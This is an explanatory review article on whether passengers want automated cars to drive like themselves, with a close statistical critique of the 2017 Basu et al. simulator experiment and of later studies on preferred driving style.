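# Do Passengers Want Automated Vehicles to Drive the Way They Drive Themselves?

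## What would it mean for a car to drive like its passenger?

An automated vehicle is a car in which a computer system does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Its designers have to choose how it drives as well as make it safe, because there are many safe ways to drive. A car can safely follow a lorry at thirty metres or sixty, pull out early or wait for a bigger gap, and take a bend at 50 km/h or 60. One option is to copy the owner's driving, which the car's sensors can easily record, and many research systems do this. Researchers disagree about whether people want to be driven that way. In the best-known experiment, described in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017), people tended to prefer a more cautious driving style than their own.

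Carmakers already have to make this choice. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the Model S owner's manual, lists five speed profiles for a system that drives under human supervision. In "Sloth" the car stays under the speed limit, in "Standard" it matches the flow of traffic, and in "Mad Max" it drives fastest and changes lanes often. Owners could also set a maximum speed until Tesla removed that setting in 2025, and the company has no plans to restore it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). Some owners complain that no profile fits both their habits and a sensible speed. Since they pay the fine if the car speeds, they would rather set the speed themselves and let the profile control the rest.

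### Putting a number on style

Driving style means the habitual choices a person or system makes about speed, following distance, braking, cornering and lane changing. It is separate from skill, since a very skilled driver can still tailgate. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) treats skill as a matter of information processing and motor ability, and notes that habits do not necessarily change as a driver gains experience. Most researchers place styles on a single scale from defensive (larger margins and lower speeds) to aggressive (smaller margins and higher speeds).

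That scale uses several measurements. Time headway is the gap to the car in front divided by one's own speed, so a gap of 30 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is 1.5 seconds. Basu and colleagues use "braking distance" to mean how far before a junction the driver first touches the brake, not how quickly the car can stop. Lateral acceleration is the sideways push in a bend, and it equals speed squared divided by the radius of the bend. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, going 20% faster, from 15 to 18 metres per second, raises it by 44%, from 2.25 to 3.24 metres per second squared. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. If two cars both brake at 3 metres per second squared, but one reaches that level in half a second and the other in two seconds, the first has four times the jerk, and its passengers will notice.

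To compare people, researchers often combine such measurements into one number. Basu and colleagues call theirs a defensiveness score. An example with four invented drivers shows how it works, with standardised values in brackets.

| Driver | Time headway (s) | Braking distance (m) | Turning speed (km/h) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 1.1 (−1.4) | 48 (−0.2) | 26 (−0.2) | −0.6 |
| Ben | 1.7 (−0.2) | 36 (−1.4) | 32 (−1.4) | −1.0 |
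| Chloe | 1.9 (+0.2) | 64 (+1.4) | 24 (+0.2) | +0.6 |
| Dev | 2.5 (+1.4) | 52 (+0.2) | 18 (+1.4) | +1.0 |
| Group mean | 1.8 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | |

Seconds and metres cannot be averaged directly, so the first step is to standardise each feature by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Mara's headway becomes (1.1 − 1.8) / 0.5 = −1.4. Her turning speed becomes (26 − 25) / 5 = +0.2, but a higher speed is less defensive, so the sign flips to −0.2. A higher number now means more defensive driving for every feature, and the score is the average of the three, (−1.4 − 0.2 − 0.2) / 3 = −0.6.

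The score is convenient but leaves out detail. Mara follows much too closely and is otherwise ordinary, but a driver who was mildly aggressive in everything could score −0.6 too. The score is relative to the group, so Mara would look timid among racing drivers. It also depends heavily on which features are included. In one of Basu and colleagues' four driving tasks, all five features are gaps to other cars, while in another both features are speeds, so the same score describes rather different behaviour in the two tasks.

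Whether a speed is aggressive also depends on the road. In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of 80 km/h, which is aggressive in town and conservative on a motorway. They therefore rescale each feature separately for every route before comparing drivers. Without a step like this, a person who commutes by motorway would look like a speeder.

### Three styles in one driver

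Mara's −0.6 is her recorded style, the way instruments measure her driving. She also has a believed style, which is how she thinks she drives, and a preferred style, which is the one she would choose when something else is driving.

Suppose Mara tries several automated rides, and the researchers score each one against the same group of four. The ride she picks as most like her own driving keeps a headway of 1.9 seconds, brakes 52 metres before the junction and turns at 24 km/h, for a score of +0.2, so she believes she is slightly on the careful side. The ride she rates highest is more careful still, with a headway of 2.2 seconds, braking at 58 metres and turns at 21 km/h, for a score of +0.8. A car that copied her records would score −0.6, which is 1.4 points below the ride she likes best and on the less careful side, contrary to what she would have predicted. If the designer only asked whether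 she wanted a car that drives like her, she might well say yes with the +0.2 car in mind, and the designer would build the −0.6 one.

A timid driver might enjoy a brisker ride than they would dare to give themselves, and for some people all three styles may be the same. Copying a person's driving works if their recorded and preferred styles match, and only experiments can show how common such people are.

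Believed style is hard to pin down because researchers measure it in two ways that may not agree. They either ask people to describe their own driving, or let them ride as passengers and say which car felt like it drove as they do. For example, a person can be right that they drive more carefully than their friends and still fail to recognise their own braking from the passenger seat.

What people want may also depend on how much responsibility for driving they still have. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard from the engineering society SAE International that supplies the usual vocabulary, sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering, speed or both, and the person is a supervising driver who must watch constantly and step in whenever safety requires it, according to SAE's summary chart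 (2022). At level 3, the person is a driver on call. The car does all the driving under certain conditions but can hand it back, giving the person some time to get ready, as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains. At levels 4 and 5, the car never relies on a person to take over, so everyone aboard is purely a passenger, though at level 4 this holds only under the conditions for which the system was designed. The design assigns these roles regardless of how people behave. Under *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the version of the standard that SAE shares with the international standards body ISO, a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

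Experiments differ in the role they give people. Basu and colleagues seated them as passengers. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used a level 1 speed controller from Porsche, and the driver can press a pedal at any moment. A driving style that suits people in one role may not suit them in the other.

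### How studies let people compare rides

The most direct test is own-style replay. Participants drive by hand and later ride in an automated car that repeats their driving, usually without knowing that it is their own. Haselberger and colleagues see completeness as the strength of replays, which reproduce every aspect of a person's driving, including those nobody thought to measure. For the same reason, researchers find it hard to change one aspect without changing others. Replays are also hard to disguise. In pilot runs, some of Basu and colleagues' participants recognised their own drives from quirks of the simulator, such as a stiff brake that had made them stop too early. The team then adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble. These changes make the blind test fairer, but the replay no longer exactly matches what the person did.

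Preset styles are easier to control because everyone rides in the same cars, say a defensive one and an aggressive one. But people can only choose among the styles offered. If most of them pick the defensive car, they may want exactly that style, something halfway between it and their own driving, or something even more cautious. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their study identified the best of a few options, not the style people actually wanted.

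Adjustable settings let people move a slider or change the following gap until they are content, instead of choosing from a menu. This can identify a preference much more precisely, provided that the setting corresponds to something people care about. Tesla's control doesn't, as the complaints show, because it adjusts speed and lane changing together.

Any of these can take place in a simulator or on a road. In a simulator, every participant meets the same traffic. But Haselberger and colleagues warn that without a moving platform, people do not feel their own acceleration and tend to drive too fast, which could make their recorded style look more aggressive than it is on the road. Moving platforms can cause motion sickness, which forced ten of the 42 participants in their study to stop. On real roads, participants feel real forces and face real risk, but the traffic differs for each of them.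 Researchers can run such a test without a finished automated car by using a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden or disguised human does part of what participants believe the automation does. The ride feels genuine, but a human driver cannot repeat a style exactly from one participant to the next, and the test depends on participants believing the automation is doing it.

Questionnaires are the cheapest method and the furthest removed from the ride itself. The Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory, which Haselberger and colleagues list among the most frequently used, has 44 items that measure how far people believe their driving is careful, angry, reckless or anxious. Earlier researchers found that its results track behaviour reasonably well, although people may shade their answers towards what sounds respectable. In *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous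 vehicle acceptance*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) used an online survey with no ride at all. They had 202 people judge how well eight stimuli, on driving behaviour, interiors and displays, exemplified their intended styles. They note that a high rating does not mean that the person likes the style. Surveys like this can help explain how people perceive and talk about styles, but they are weak evidence about what anyone would enjoy on an actual ride.

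### The assumption that people want a copy

Suppose a designer does want a personal style. Three families of methods are on offer.

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a neural network learns to do what the person did in each situation. Small errors can accumulate as the car enters situations the person never demonstrated.

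Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's driving preferences from how they drive. An algorithm searches for a formula, called a reward function, that weighs such things as speed, distance and smoothness and gives the demonstrated driving the best score. The car then plans its own drives to score well on that formula, including on roads where the person has never been.

In preference elicitation, people rate rides, choose between two rides, change a setting or correct the car as it drives, and the system adjusts to their feedback. They don't have to demonstrate how they drive, and the system can in principle arrive at a style they have never used themselves.

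The first two became popular because tuning a driving system's many parameters by hand is slow and often gives poor results. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* proposed that an expert should show preferences by driving instead of writing them down as numbers. That is sensible when the expert is demonstrating how a vehicle ought to behave. In 2015, Markus Kuderer, Shilpa Gulati and Wolfram Burgard extended the idea to ordinary users in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, where people would demonstrate the style they wanted by driving the car manually. This assumes that the way people drive shows how they want an automated car to drive. *Human-like Planning of Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles* likewise describes its planner as learning the styles of individual "passengers" from manoeuvres that people had demonstrated.

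There are arguments that passengers want a car to drive as they would. Basu and colleagues, who went on to challenge this idea, pointed to back-seat drivers, whose complaints suggest that people want whoever is driving to do what they would do. Haselberger and colleagues note that people often trust their own skill more than the vehicle's. They call the preference for one's own style the "dominant presumption" in the field and say that researchers mostly leave it unstated.

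Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) state in *STAGE* that people who choose an automated system "would expect" its style to closely resemble their own habit. Their evidence for this is thin. They cite work suggesting that a car that behaves very differently from human drivers can lose its user's trust, but a car can drive like a human without driving like its owner.

Liu and colleagues recorded people who deliberately drove in varied styles in a simulator, and trained a network to imitate the recordings. The network also learned a style value from pairs of recorded actions, one more aggressive than the other. A fixed rule identified the more aggressive action from speed, throttle and, when another vehicle was within 20 metres, closeness and lane deviation. The user sets a slider from −1 (conservative) to +1 (aggressive), and the car drives accordingly. Someone who wants a gentler ride than their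 own driving can move the slider down, so the system would work just as well if their premise, that passengers want a car to drive as they do, were false. They tested how closely the generated style followed a human recording and how much of each route the car completed safely (92% on average, against 51% for plain behavioural cloning), but did not report whether riders liked the result. They acknowledge that the same slider position can seem aggressive in one place and mild in another.

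Schwager and colleagues argue more broadly that developers of personalised driving functions usually check how well the system mimics a person's manual driving, but not whether the person is more satisfied. This criticism applies only partly to Dong and colleagues, who recorded 50 people on short simulated routes, tuned a driving model to each person's recordings, and scored the result for similarity, with values near 1 meaning an almost identical style. On average, two sets of drives by the same person scored 0.94, and drives by different people scored 0.68. Tuning raised the model's similarity to its target driver from 0.665 to 0.680, a small but consistent gain. The tuned model still seems to be only about as similar to its target driver as two different people are to each other.

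Fifty people also chose between the tuned model and the untuned one, and about three quarters chose the tuned one. They may have chosen it for its better general driving rather than for its copying, because the tuning had raised the model's score on a standard driving measure from 58 to 70. The comparison didn't include a car that drove more cautiously than they did.

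## What did the 2017 experiment find, and how strong is it?

Basu and colleagues expected people to want a driving style different from their own, because riding in a car is different from driving one. They tested this on fifteen students. On their first visit to the laboratory, the students drove a simulated course, and on their second they rode through parts of it in cars with four different driving styles. One of the four was a replay of their own driving, though nobody told them so. The students generally preferred a more cautious ride, and they usually thought the ride they liked best was the one most like their own driving.

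### Two visits to a simulator

The equipment was a classroom projection screen and a table with a gaming steering wheel and pedals. The students practised for five to ten minutes, until they felt they were driving as they normally would. They then drove 9.6 miles through 14 manoeuvres, such as joining an expressway, turning at lights and parking. The team asked them to drive as they would on real roads and to treat speed limits the way they usually did. Afterwards the students rated how similar this was to their everyday driving on a scale from −3 to +3, and the most common answer was +1. Several complained about the brakes or the steering. One student, who gave a −2, missed the feeling of motion.

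For the second visit, the team chose six of the manoeuvres and combined them into four test tasks:

- Task 1: on the expressway, the car in front slows down, so the student's car changes lane and later moves back.
- Task 2: the same, except that another car is approaching fast in the lane it wants to enter, and it has to move back into a steady stream of traffic.
- Task 3: the car approaches a junction with a stop light, then turns left on green.
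- Task 4: the car approaches a green light and turns right without stopping.

Students rode through each task four times in random order, with an aggressive car, a defensive car, a replay of their own driving and a replay of another participant's. The team made the aggressive and defensive styles by demonstrating them in the simulator. After each set of four rides, the students rated every ride from 1 to 7 for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The ride they rated highest for everyday use counted as their preferred style, and the ride they rated highest for similarity counted as their believed style.

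The team disguised the replay by changing the scenery, smoothing the steering, reordering the tasks and leaving out more than half of the original manoeuvres. The traffic had to behave as before, or the recorded driving would not have made sense. They smoothed the steering only on the expressway stretches, by 15% in the one example they published, using a filter that left the distances to other cars unchanged. They also avoided the phrase "driving style" when recruiting people and running the sessions.

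Replays of the students' own driving could still show inexperience with the simulator. According to the paper, students who had been driving for a year or less could not use it properly, and a replay reproduces clumsy braking as well as a short following distance. If whoever demonstrated the two reference styles had more practice with the simulator, some students may have marked down their own replay because it was clumsy rather than aggressive.

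The team gave each student a defensiveness score for every task and averaged the four scores. All fifteen students were within 0.75 standard deviations of the group's average, nine on the aggressive side and six on the defensive side. Thirteen fell between the two reference cars, which the team took as a sign that the cars were sensible examples of aggressive and defensive driving. But averaging the cars' published scores over the four tasks gives −1.24 for the aggressive car and +0.65 for the defensive one. The aggressive car was therefore much more aggressive than any student, while two students drove more defensively than the defensive car.

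### More caution on two tasks out of four

Across all tasks, the students' preferred styles were more defensive than their recorded ones (t = −2.58, p = .012). The t value is the average difference divided by its margin of uncertainty. The p value means that if there were no real difference and the test's assumptions held, a difference at least this large would occur in about one in 80 such experiments. The average difference was modest, about a third of the standard deviation of the individual differences.

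The effect also varied by task. When Basu and colleagues analysed each task separately, they found a significant difference only on tasks 2 and 3. On task 1, students instead preferred, on average, a slightly more aggressive ride than their own, although this difference was not significant. The team attributes this to several students who had driven task 1 more defensively than the defensive car and still liked that car best. Three students complained that their own lane changes were too cautious, without knowing that the lane changes were theirs. One remarked that the car had left a lot of room, "more than I would have probably".

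Nine of the fifteen students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. By itself, this is weak evidence against copying a passenger's driving style. If every student picked their own replay 80% of the time, each would still have a 59% chance of picking something else at least once in four tasks, so we would expect about nine of the fifteen to do so.

The other six gave their own replay the highest or joint highest rating on all four tasks. A person choosing at random among four cars would do that once in 256 attempts, so we would expect none of the fifteen people to do it by chance. Ties make it somewhat more likely, but hardly enough to produce six. Some of these students seem to have liked their own driving, even though they did not know for certain that it was theirs. A car that copied its owner would have worked well for them.

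The 2017 data show a difference in averages, and a large minority of participants never departed from their own style. Schwager and colleagues overstate this result when they cite the experiment as one of two that found that "all drivers" prefer a more defensive style from a driver assistance system. Haselberger and colleagues cite it more accurately, among other studies, as evidence that some individuals may favour more conservative driving.

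### The ride they took for their own

In the best-known result, between 80% and 93% of the students on each task preferred the ride they had rated as most similar to their own driving. The correlation between the defensiveness of the style they preferred and that of the style they believed was theirs was .86, where 1 would be a perfect match. Yet on each task between 46% and 67% failed to pick out the actual replay of their own driving, and the correlation between believed and recorded style was only .40. Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

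The students still did at least a little better than chance on every task, since someone guessing blindly among four rides would be wrong 75% of the time. A correlation of .40 is moderate for studies of human behaviour, though the paper describes it as "little". The students seem to have had a vague sense of their own style, which helped some of them but wasn't reliable. Haselberger and colleagues saw roughly the same thing with their replays, which 18% of participants clearly recognised and another 59% recognised in part.

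On tasks 2 and 3, several students thought they drove more defensively than they did, and on task 1 several thought they drove slightly more aggressively than they did. On all three tasks, preferences shifted in the same direction as these mistakes.

This could have happened in two ways. Students may have had an idea of themselves as drivers and wanted a car to match it, as the paper's slogan suggests. Or they may have liked one of the rides and assumed, because they liked it, that the car drove as they would. They gave both ratings in the same interview, right after the rides, so one answer could easily have influenced the other. The high correlation fits both explanations equally well. It also adds little to the 80–93% figure, because anyone who names the same car twice automatically gets the same score twice.

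The difference matters to a designer because if people want a car that matches their self-image, showing them how they really drive might change what they want. If they instead claim as their own whatever style they like, asking which car drives like them only reveals which one they like. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having people identify their own driving on one day and rate the rides for everyday use on another, or by having them describe their driving in detail before any ride. Basu and colleagues didn't do this, but they noted a practical advantage under either explanation, which is that a car that drives in someone's preferred style will probably seem to that person to drive like them.

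### Sixty choices from fifteen people

The statistical test treated about 60 pairs of recorded and preferred styles as independent, even though they came from only 15 students, who each supplied four pairs, one per task. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, compares measuring the height of ten people once with measuring one person ten times. Only the first provides ten pieces of information about people's height.

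In one of Lazic's examples, researchers test ten rats on three consecutive days and analyse the 30 results as if they came from 30 rats. They get a p value of .045, just under the usual .05 threshold for significance. With the same t value but the correct count of ten rats, the p value is .069. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* discusses mice that receive the same treatment more than once, and explains that this mistake matters when researchers want to draw conclusions about a wider population. Basu and colleagues wanted to draw such conclusions, since their claim is about users of autonomous cars in general.

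The mistake's effect on the result depends on how similar the shift from recorded to preferred style was across each student's four answers. A standard correction, which is not in the paper, divides the t value by the square root of 1 + 3ρ, where ρ is the correlation between one student's shifts and 3 is the number of answers per student minus one. The corrected t value then has to exceed 2.14, the threshold for fifteen people.

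If ρ is 0, t stays at 2.58 and the finding remains statistically significant. If ρ is 0.15, t falls to 2.14, right at the threshold for significance. If ρ is 0.3, t is 1.87 and p is about .08. The paper doesn't report ρ. It was probably above zero, since six students showed little or no shift on any task, but people shifted in different directions on different tasks, which would have kept it down. The main finding may therefore not be significant. Averaging each student's four shifts before running the test, one of the remedies Lazic recommends, would have shown whether it is.

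Ties are a smaller problem. When a student gave two rides the same top rating, the team entered both as separate data points, which gave that student more weight than one with a single favorite. But the reported statistics imply only about 61 data points, so ties were probably rare, unless some ratings were missing.

The correlations have the same weakness. In the worst case, each contains only as much information as fifteen independent points. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between preferred and believed style would then run from about .62 to .95, so this link is strong even at the low end. For believed and recorded style, the interval would run from about −.14 to .76, so the experiment doesn't show whether people have almost no idea how they drive or quite a good one. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of user studies in robotics, cites a recommendation of about 250 participants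 for measuring a correlation reliably.

The same review explains why small studies tend to exaggerate effects. With few participants, only a large difference reaches significance, so the small studies that report a significant effect are disproportionately those where chance inflated it. With 15 participants, a paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference is about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, urge researchers who study people and robots to do this kind of calculation when they design a study. For the 2017 experiment, the calculation suggests that the direction of the shift is more trustworthy than its size.

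### What would a random choice look like?

Offering only four rides hides the style the students would have liked most, and it can also create a difference between recorded and preferred style where no preference exists.

If students didn't care how the car drives and picked one of the four rides at random, their choices would on average have the average score of the four cars. The paper gives the aggressive and defensive cars' scores for each task. The other two rides are recordings of participants, and if participants' scores average zero on each task, these two add nothing to the expected sum. The expected score of a random pick is then the sum of the aggressive and defensive cars' scores divided by four, which on task 1 is (−0.768 − 0.222) / 4, or about −0.25. Since the students' own scores average zero, their random picks would look like a preference for a more aggressive style than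 their own.

The random-pick column in this table is this reference's own calculation, and the other figures come from the paper.

| Task | Aggressive car | Defensive car | Random pick | What the students preferred, compared with their own style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lane change | −0.77 | −0.22 | −0.25 | More aggressive, not significant |
| 2. Lane change in tight traffic | −0.89 | +1.33 | +0.11 | More defensive, significant |
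| 3. Stop light and left turn | −1.82 | +0.77 | −0.26 | More defensive, significant |
| 4. Right turn on green | −1.49 | +0.72 | −0.19 | No significant difference |

Chance alone would produce a shift towards aggressive driving on task 1, so the reversal there needs no other explanation. The "defensive" car scored below zero, meaning it was slightly more aggressive than the average student. Anyone who wanted a more cautious car could choose one only if one of the two recordings of participants happened to be more cautious. Task 1 was therefore a poor test of whether people want a more careful car. The three students who thought their own lane changes left too much room are better evidence that some people don't.

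On task 3, random picks would also have shifted the average towards aggressive driving, but the students' picks shifted it significantly towards defensive driving. The selection of cars can't explain that, so task 3 is the experiment's best evidence that people want more caution than they show when driving. Task 2 is less convincing because random picks would have produced a small defensive shift there too. On task 4, the effect of chance may have hidden a mild preference for caution.

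The calculation also casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that people's preferences depend on the driving situation. The team based this on the difference between preferred and recorded style, which varied significantly from task to task (p = .010). They may well be right, but the cars on offer also varied from task to task, so students choosing at random would also have shown a different average shift on each one. To test whether the situation matters, researchers would need to offer a similar spread of styles in every situation.

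All this assumes that participants' scores average zero on each task, which depends on how the team standardised the features. According to the paper, they normalised each feature across participants "irrespective of the task". If they did this separately for each task, the average must be zero. But they may have pooled the tasks that share a feature. Following distance, for instance, counts towards the score on both task 1 and task 2. If participants left longer gaps on task 1 than on task 2, pooling would make their average score positive on task 1 and negative on task 2.

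To allow for this, let m be the students' own average score on a task. A random pick then differs from their own style, on average, by a quarter of the sum of the two reference scores, minus half of m. A positive m on task 1 would shift random picks further towards aggressive driving. A negative m on task 2 would shift them further towards defensive driving, so chance could account for more of the task 2 result than the table suggests.

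The task 3 result holds despite this complication. Chance would favour defensive driving there only if m were below −0.53. Only two of the five features on task 3, the speed at the junction and the maximum speed in the turn, also occur on another task. When two groups of equal size are pooled and standardised, neither group's average can be more than one standard deviation from the overall average. Two such features out of five can therefore move m by at most 0.4, which is not enough. This assumes that the team standardised using the students' drives alone, without the reference cars.

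Researchers have more recently avoided the limited choice by letting people adjust the car themselves. In one such study, *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), fourteen people still ended up with more cautious driving than their own.

### No motion, and mostly young drivers

The simulator did not move, which could have distorted the results in both directions. The inflated speeds that Haselberger and colleagues warn of would have widened the gap between recorded and preferred style. But a passenger who can't feel hard braking has less reason to dislike it, so on a real road the aggressive car might have been even less popular, and the students might have wanted still more caution.

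The effect on speed may be small. *Fidelity Assessment of Motion Platform Cueing* compared people driving in a simulator with different amounts of motion and found hardly any difference in their average or maximum speed. However, the amount of motion did affect how accurately they braked and how hard they braked at most. This is a problem for task 3, where two of the five features, the distance at which the driver starts to brake and the time to stop, depend on braking. A motionless simulator may have recorded people's normal driving badly in this task, which also provides the strongest evidence for a cautious preference.

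Twelve of the students were between 18 and 24 years old, and the other three were 30 or 31. They had been driving for about five and a half years on average. The team had screened applicants to get a range of driving experience and self-described habits, but most participants placed themselves near the middle of a scale from conservative to adventurous, and only one described himself as conservative. The results may not apply to a sixty-year-old who has driven every day for decades. Haselberger and colleagues cite two studies in which the preferred style depended on age.

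### Driving as a way of showing what one wants

Basu and colleagues compared their main finding with earlier research showing that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. They still thought cars should adapt to individual users, but not by recording how those users drive, because people who can easily demonstrate their own driving may not be able to demonstrate how they want to be driven.

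Basu (2019), in the doctoral thesis *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, built on this argument by asking people to compare rides instead of demonstrating them. The abstract says the experiment shows that people do not want their cars to drive like them and want a significantly more defensive car. But the chapter on the experiment calls it a "preliminary proof of concept", which is a fairer description because the participants were fifteen students in a simulator.

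The argument against relying on demonstrations holds if recorded and preferred styles differ so often and unpredictably that a designer can't safely treat one as the other, even if most people don't want a more defensive car. The experiment supports this argument better than it supports any general rule about caution. Some students liked their own driving on every task, others wanted a gentler ride at the lights, and a few found their own lane changes too timid. Recordings of their driving would not have shown which students had which preference.

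## Which later studies find that people want a more cautious ride than they give themselves?

Like the 2017 experiment, most of the experiments in this section found that people tend to rate a gentle automated ride above a copy of their own driving, or above a brisk ride. It is less clear how much more caution they want. Only some of the researchers measured how their participants drove, and in those experiments, part of the difference between the participants' driving and the ride they preferred may come from how a computer controls a car rather than from the participants' choices.

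### Their own steering on a country road

Haselberger and colleagues used a much better simulator than the 2017 team did. Participants sat in a complete car cabin on a moving platform and travelled along a five-kilometre digital copy of a real rural road with more than 30 bends. Ten people dropped out with motion sickness, leaving 32 with an average age of 29. Each rode in four driving styles, in clear weather and in rain, and met four oncoming trucks on every ride.

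A computer model produced three of the styles, using settings from an earlier study of people driving on real rural roads. The "passive" car drove like someone at the 15th percentile of that group, near the gentle end, and the "sportive" car like someone at the 85th. The lane-centre car kept to the middle of the lane and had an average driver's limits on acceleration. Sideways acceleration was limited to 3.9 metres per second squared for the passive car, 4.7 for the lane-centre car and 5.7 for the sportive car. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, those limits would allow about 71, 78 and 86 km/h.

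The fourth style replayed each participant's own steering, which the team had recorded while participants thought they were only getting to know the route.

| Style | Comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Relaxation, no oncoming traffic | Relaxation, oncoming truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| Lane centre | 7.92 | 7.94 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Own steering | 7.06 | 6.96 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
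| Sportive | 5.80 | 5.73 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The passive car scored about 1.4 points out of ten higher than the replay for both comfort and satisfaction, or roughly two thirds of a standard deviation. Rain widened the gap between the gentlest and the roughest ride. The sportive car's comfort rating fell from 6.25 to 5.34, while the passive car's fell only slightly, from 8.53 to 8.27.

Ratings of the replay varied more than ratings of the passive car, with standard deviations of about 2.5 and 1.4 for comfort. This is to be expected, since each person rode in a different replay, and it suggests that some people liked theirs. Haselberger and colleagues write that a majority preferred the passive style, but they publish average ratings, not the number of people who preferred each style.

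The main weakness is that the replay copied only part of how each person drove. During the manual drives, the computer controlled the speed and participants only steered, because the team wanted to isolate steering. Someone who would normally slow down before a bend had to take it at the computer's speed, then sat through the same bend as a passenger. They may have marked the replay down for a speed they never chose. The result therefore applies to steering and position in the lane, and is little evidence of whether people would like a full copy of their driving.

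As in 2017, lack of practice may also have lowered the replay's scores. Half the participants had never driven a simulator before, and the clear-weather replay was recorded on the participants' first trip along the route. The lane-centre car also scored higher than the replay, even though its limits were only those of an average driver. Some people may have preferred steady computer steering to their own. Replays of the rain drive scored slightly better than replays of the dry one, though not significantly. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that people drove more carefully in the rain, but the rain drive always came second, so they had also had more practice.

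### Did people want caution, or just room for trucks?

The passive car was programmed to shift about 22 centimetres away from oncoming trucks. The sportive car shifted one centimetre and the lane-centre car didn't shift at all. The replay shifted as far as the participant had when steering, but the paper doesn't report that distance. Since the 22 centimetres came from the 15th percentile of real drivers, most replays probably gave trucks less room than the passive car did. So people may have liked the passive car for reacting to trucks, not for being cautious in general.

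The relaxation ratings that participants gave during the ride allow a rough check. Participants rated the passive car 0.39 points higher than the replay when there was no oncoming traffic, and 0.65 points higher when a truck was approaching. Reacting to trucks can explain some of the difference, but more than half of it was present without oncoming traffic.

The comparison between the passive car and the lane-centre car is cleaner, because a computer steered both. The passive car led by only 0.14 points on an empty road and by 0.31 with a truck approaching. This suggests that people clearly dislike a sportive ride, but making an average ride gentler matters less to them than moving over for a truck. Only 15% of participants said they had clearly noticed the cars reacting differently to oncoming traffic.

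These differences are approximate because the team repeated the 2017 experiment's mistake of treating well over a thousand relaxation ratings from 32 people as independent. The dropouts probably matter less. People who feel sick in a moving simulator might especially want a gentle ride, so losing them would, if anything, have made the preference for caution look weaker.

### Letting people set the car themselves

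Shah and colleagues had fourteen participants drive on a simulated highway, also on a moving platform, and then ride in an automated car that they could adjust from a dashboard display. They could change how steadily the car held its speed, how hard it accelerated, how it changed lanes and overtook, and how far it stayed behind other cars. Each change took effect at once, and the team encouraged people to explore until they found the ride comfortable and acceptable.

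The team then compared the average speed, time headway, jerk and distance from the middle of the lane in the two drives. The automated rides were slower, smoother and better centred, and they kept longer headways. This was true both for people who drove conservatively by hand and for those who drove aggressively. The text of the paper does not include the size of the differences in km/h or seconds.

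The better centring is weak evidence of what people want, because none of the controls the paper describes sets the car's position in the lane. A computer can follow the middle of a lane more closely than people do, so the automated rides would have been better centred whatever anyone preferred.

People partly chose how smooth the ride was, because they could set how hard the car accelerated. But a human foot makes many small corrections that a computer doesn't, and each adds jerk, so even someone who wanted the car to drive exactly as they do might have ended up with a smoother ride. It would help to know which acceleration settings people chose. If most chose a gentle one when harsher ones were available, the smoothness would be some evidence of what they prefer.

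Speed and headway are better evidence, since a computer can keep a one-second gap as easily as a two-second gap, but there are still other possible explanations. If the car started out with cautious settings, people who changed little would look as if they had chosen caution. A person who set the car to overtake less readily might also have spent longer behind slow traffic, and so had a lower average speed without wanting to go slower. The team also had everyone drive by hand first, so that they would know the simulator before they used the automation, but this means the manual recordings come from when they knew it least.

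Shah and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that people's preferences were often "inversely related" to their own driving. They base this on cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For each person, the study compared four features of their driving by hand with the same four features of the ride they had set up. Most of the similarities were negative.

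That doesn't show that people want the opposite of their own style. The team seems to have standardised the manual and automated drives separately, so each number shows how a person compared with the rest of the group in that condition. An example with an invented driver, Nia, and only two of the features shows how this can mislead.

| | Speed (km/h) | Headway (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual: group mean (standard deviation) | 120 (5) | 1.5 (0.3) |
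| Manual: Nia | 115, standardised −1 | 1.8, standardised +1 |
| Automated: group mean (standard deviation) | 115 (2) | 2.0 (0.2) |
| Automated: Nia | 116, standardised +0.5 | 1.9, standardised −0.5 |

Nia has chosen a ride almost identical to her own driving. But she is slower than average in the first group and slightly faster than average in the second, because everyone else slowed down and she didn't. Her headway also moves from one side of the average to the other. Her cosine similarity is −1, the lowest possible value, even though a copy of her own driving would have suited her very well.

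If the team instead standardised all the drives together, negative values would be expected for a different reason. Most manual drives would be faster than the overall average and most automated rides slower, so the negative values would only reflect the fact that people slowed down. With fourteen people, chance could also contribute. If positive and negative values were equally likely, ten or more of the fourteen would be negative about 9% of the time.

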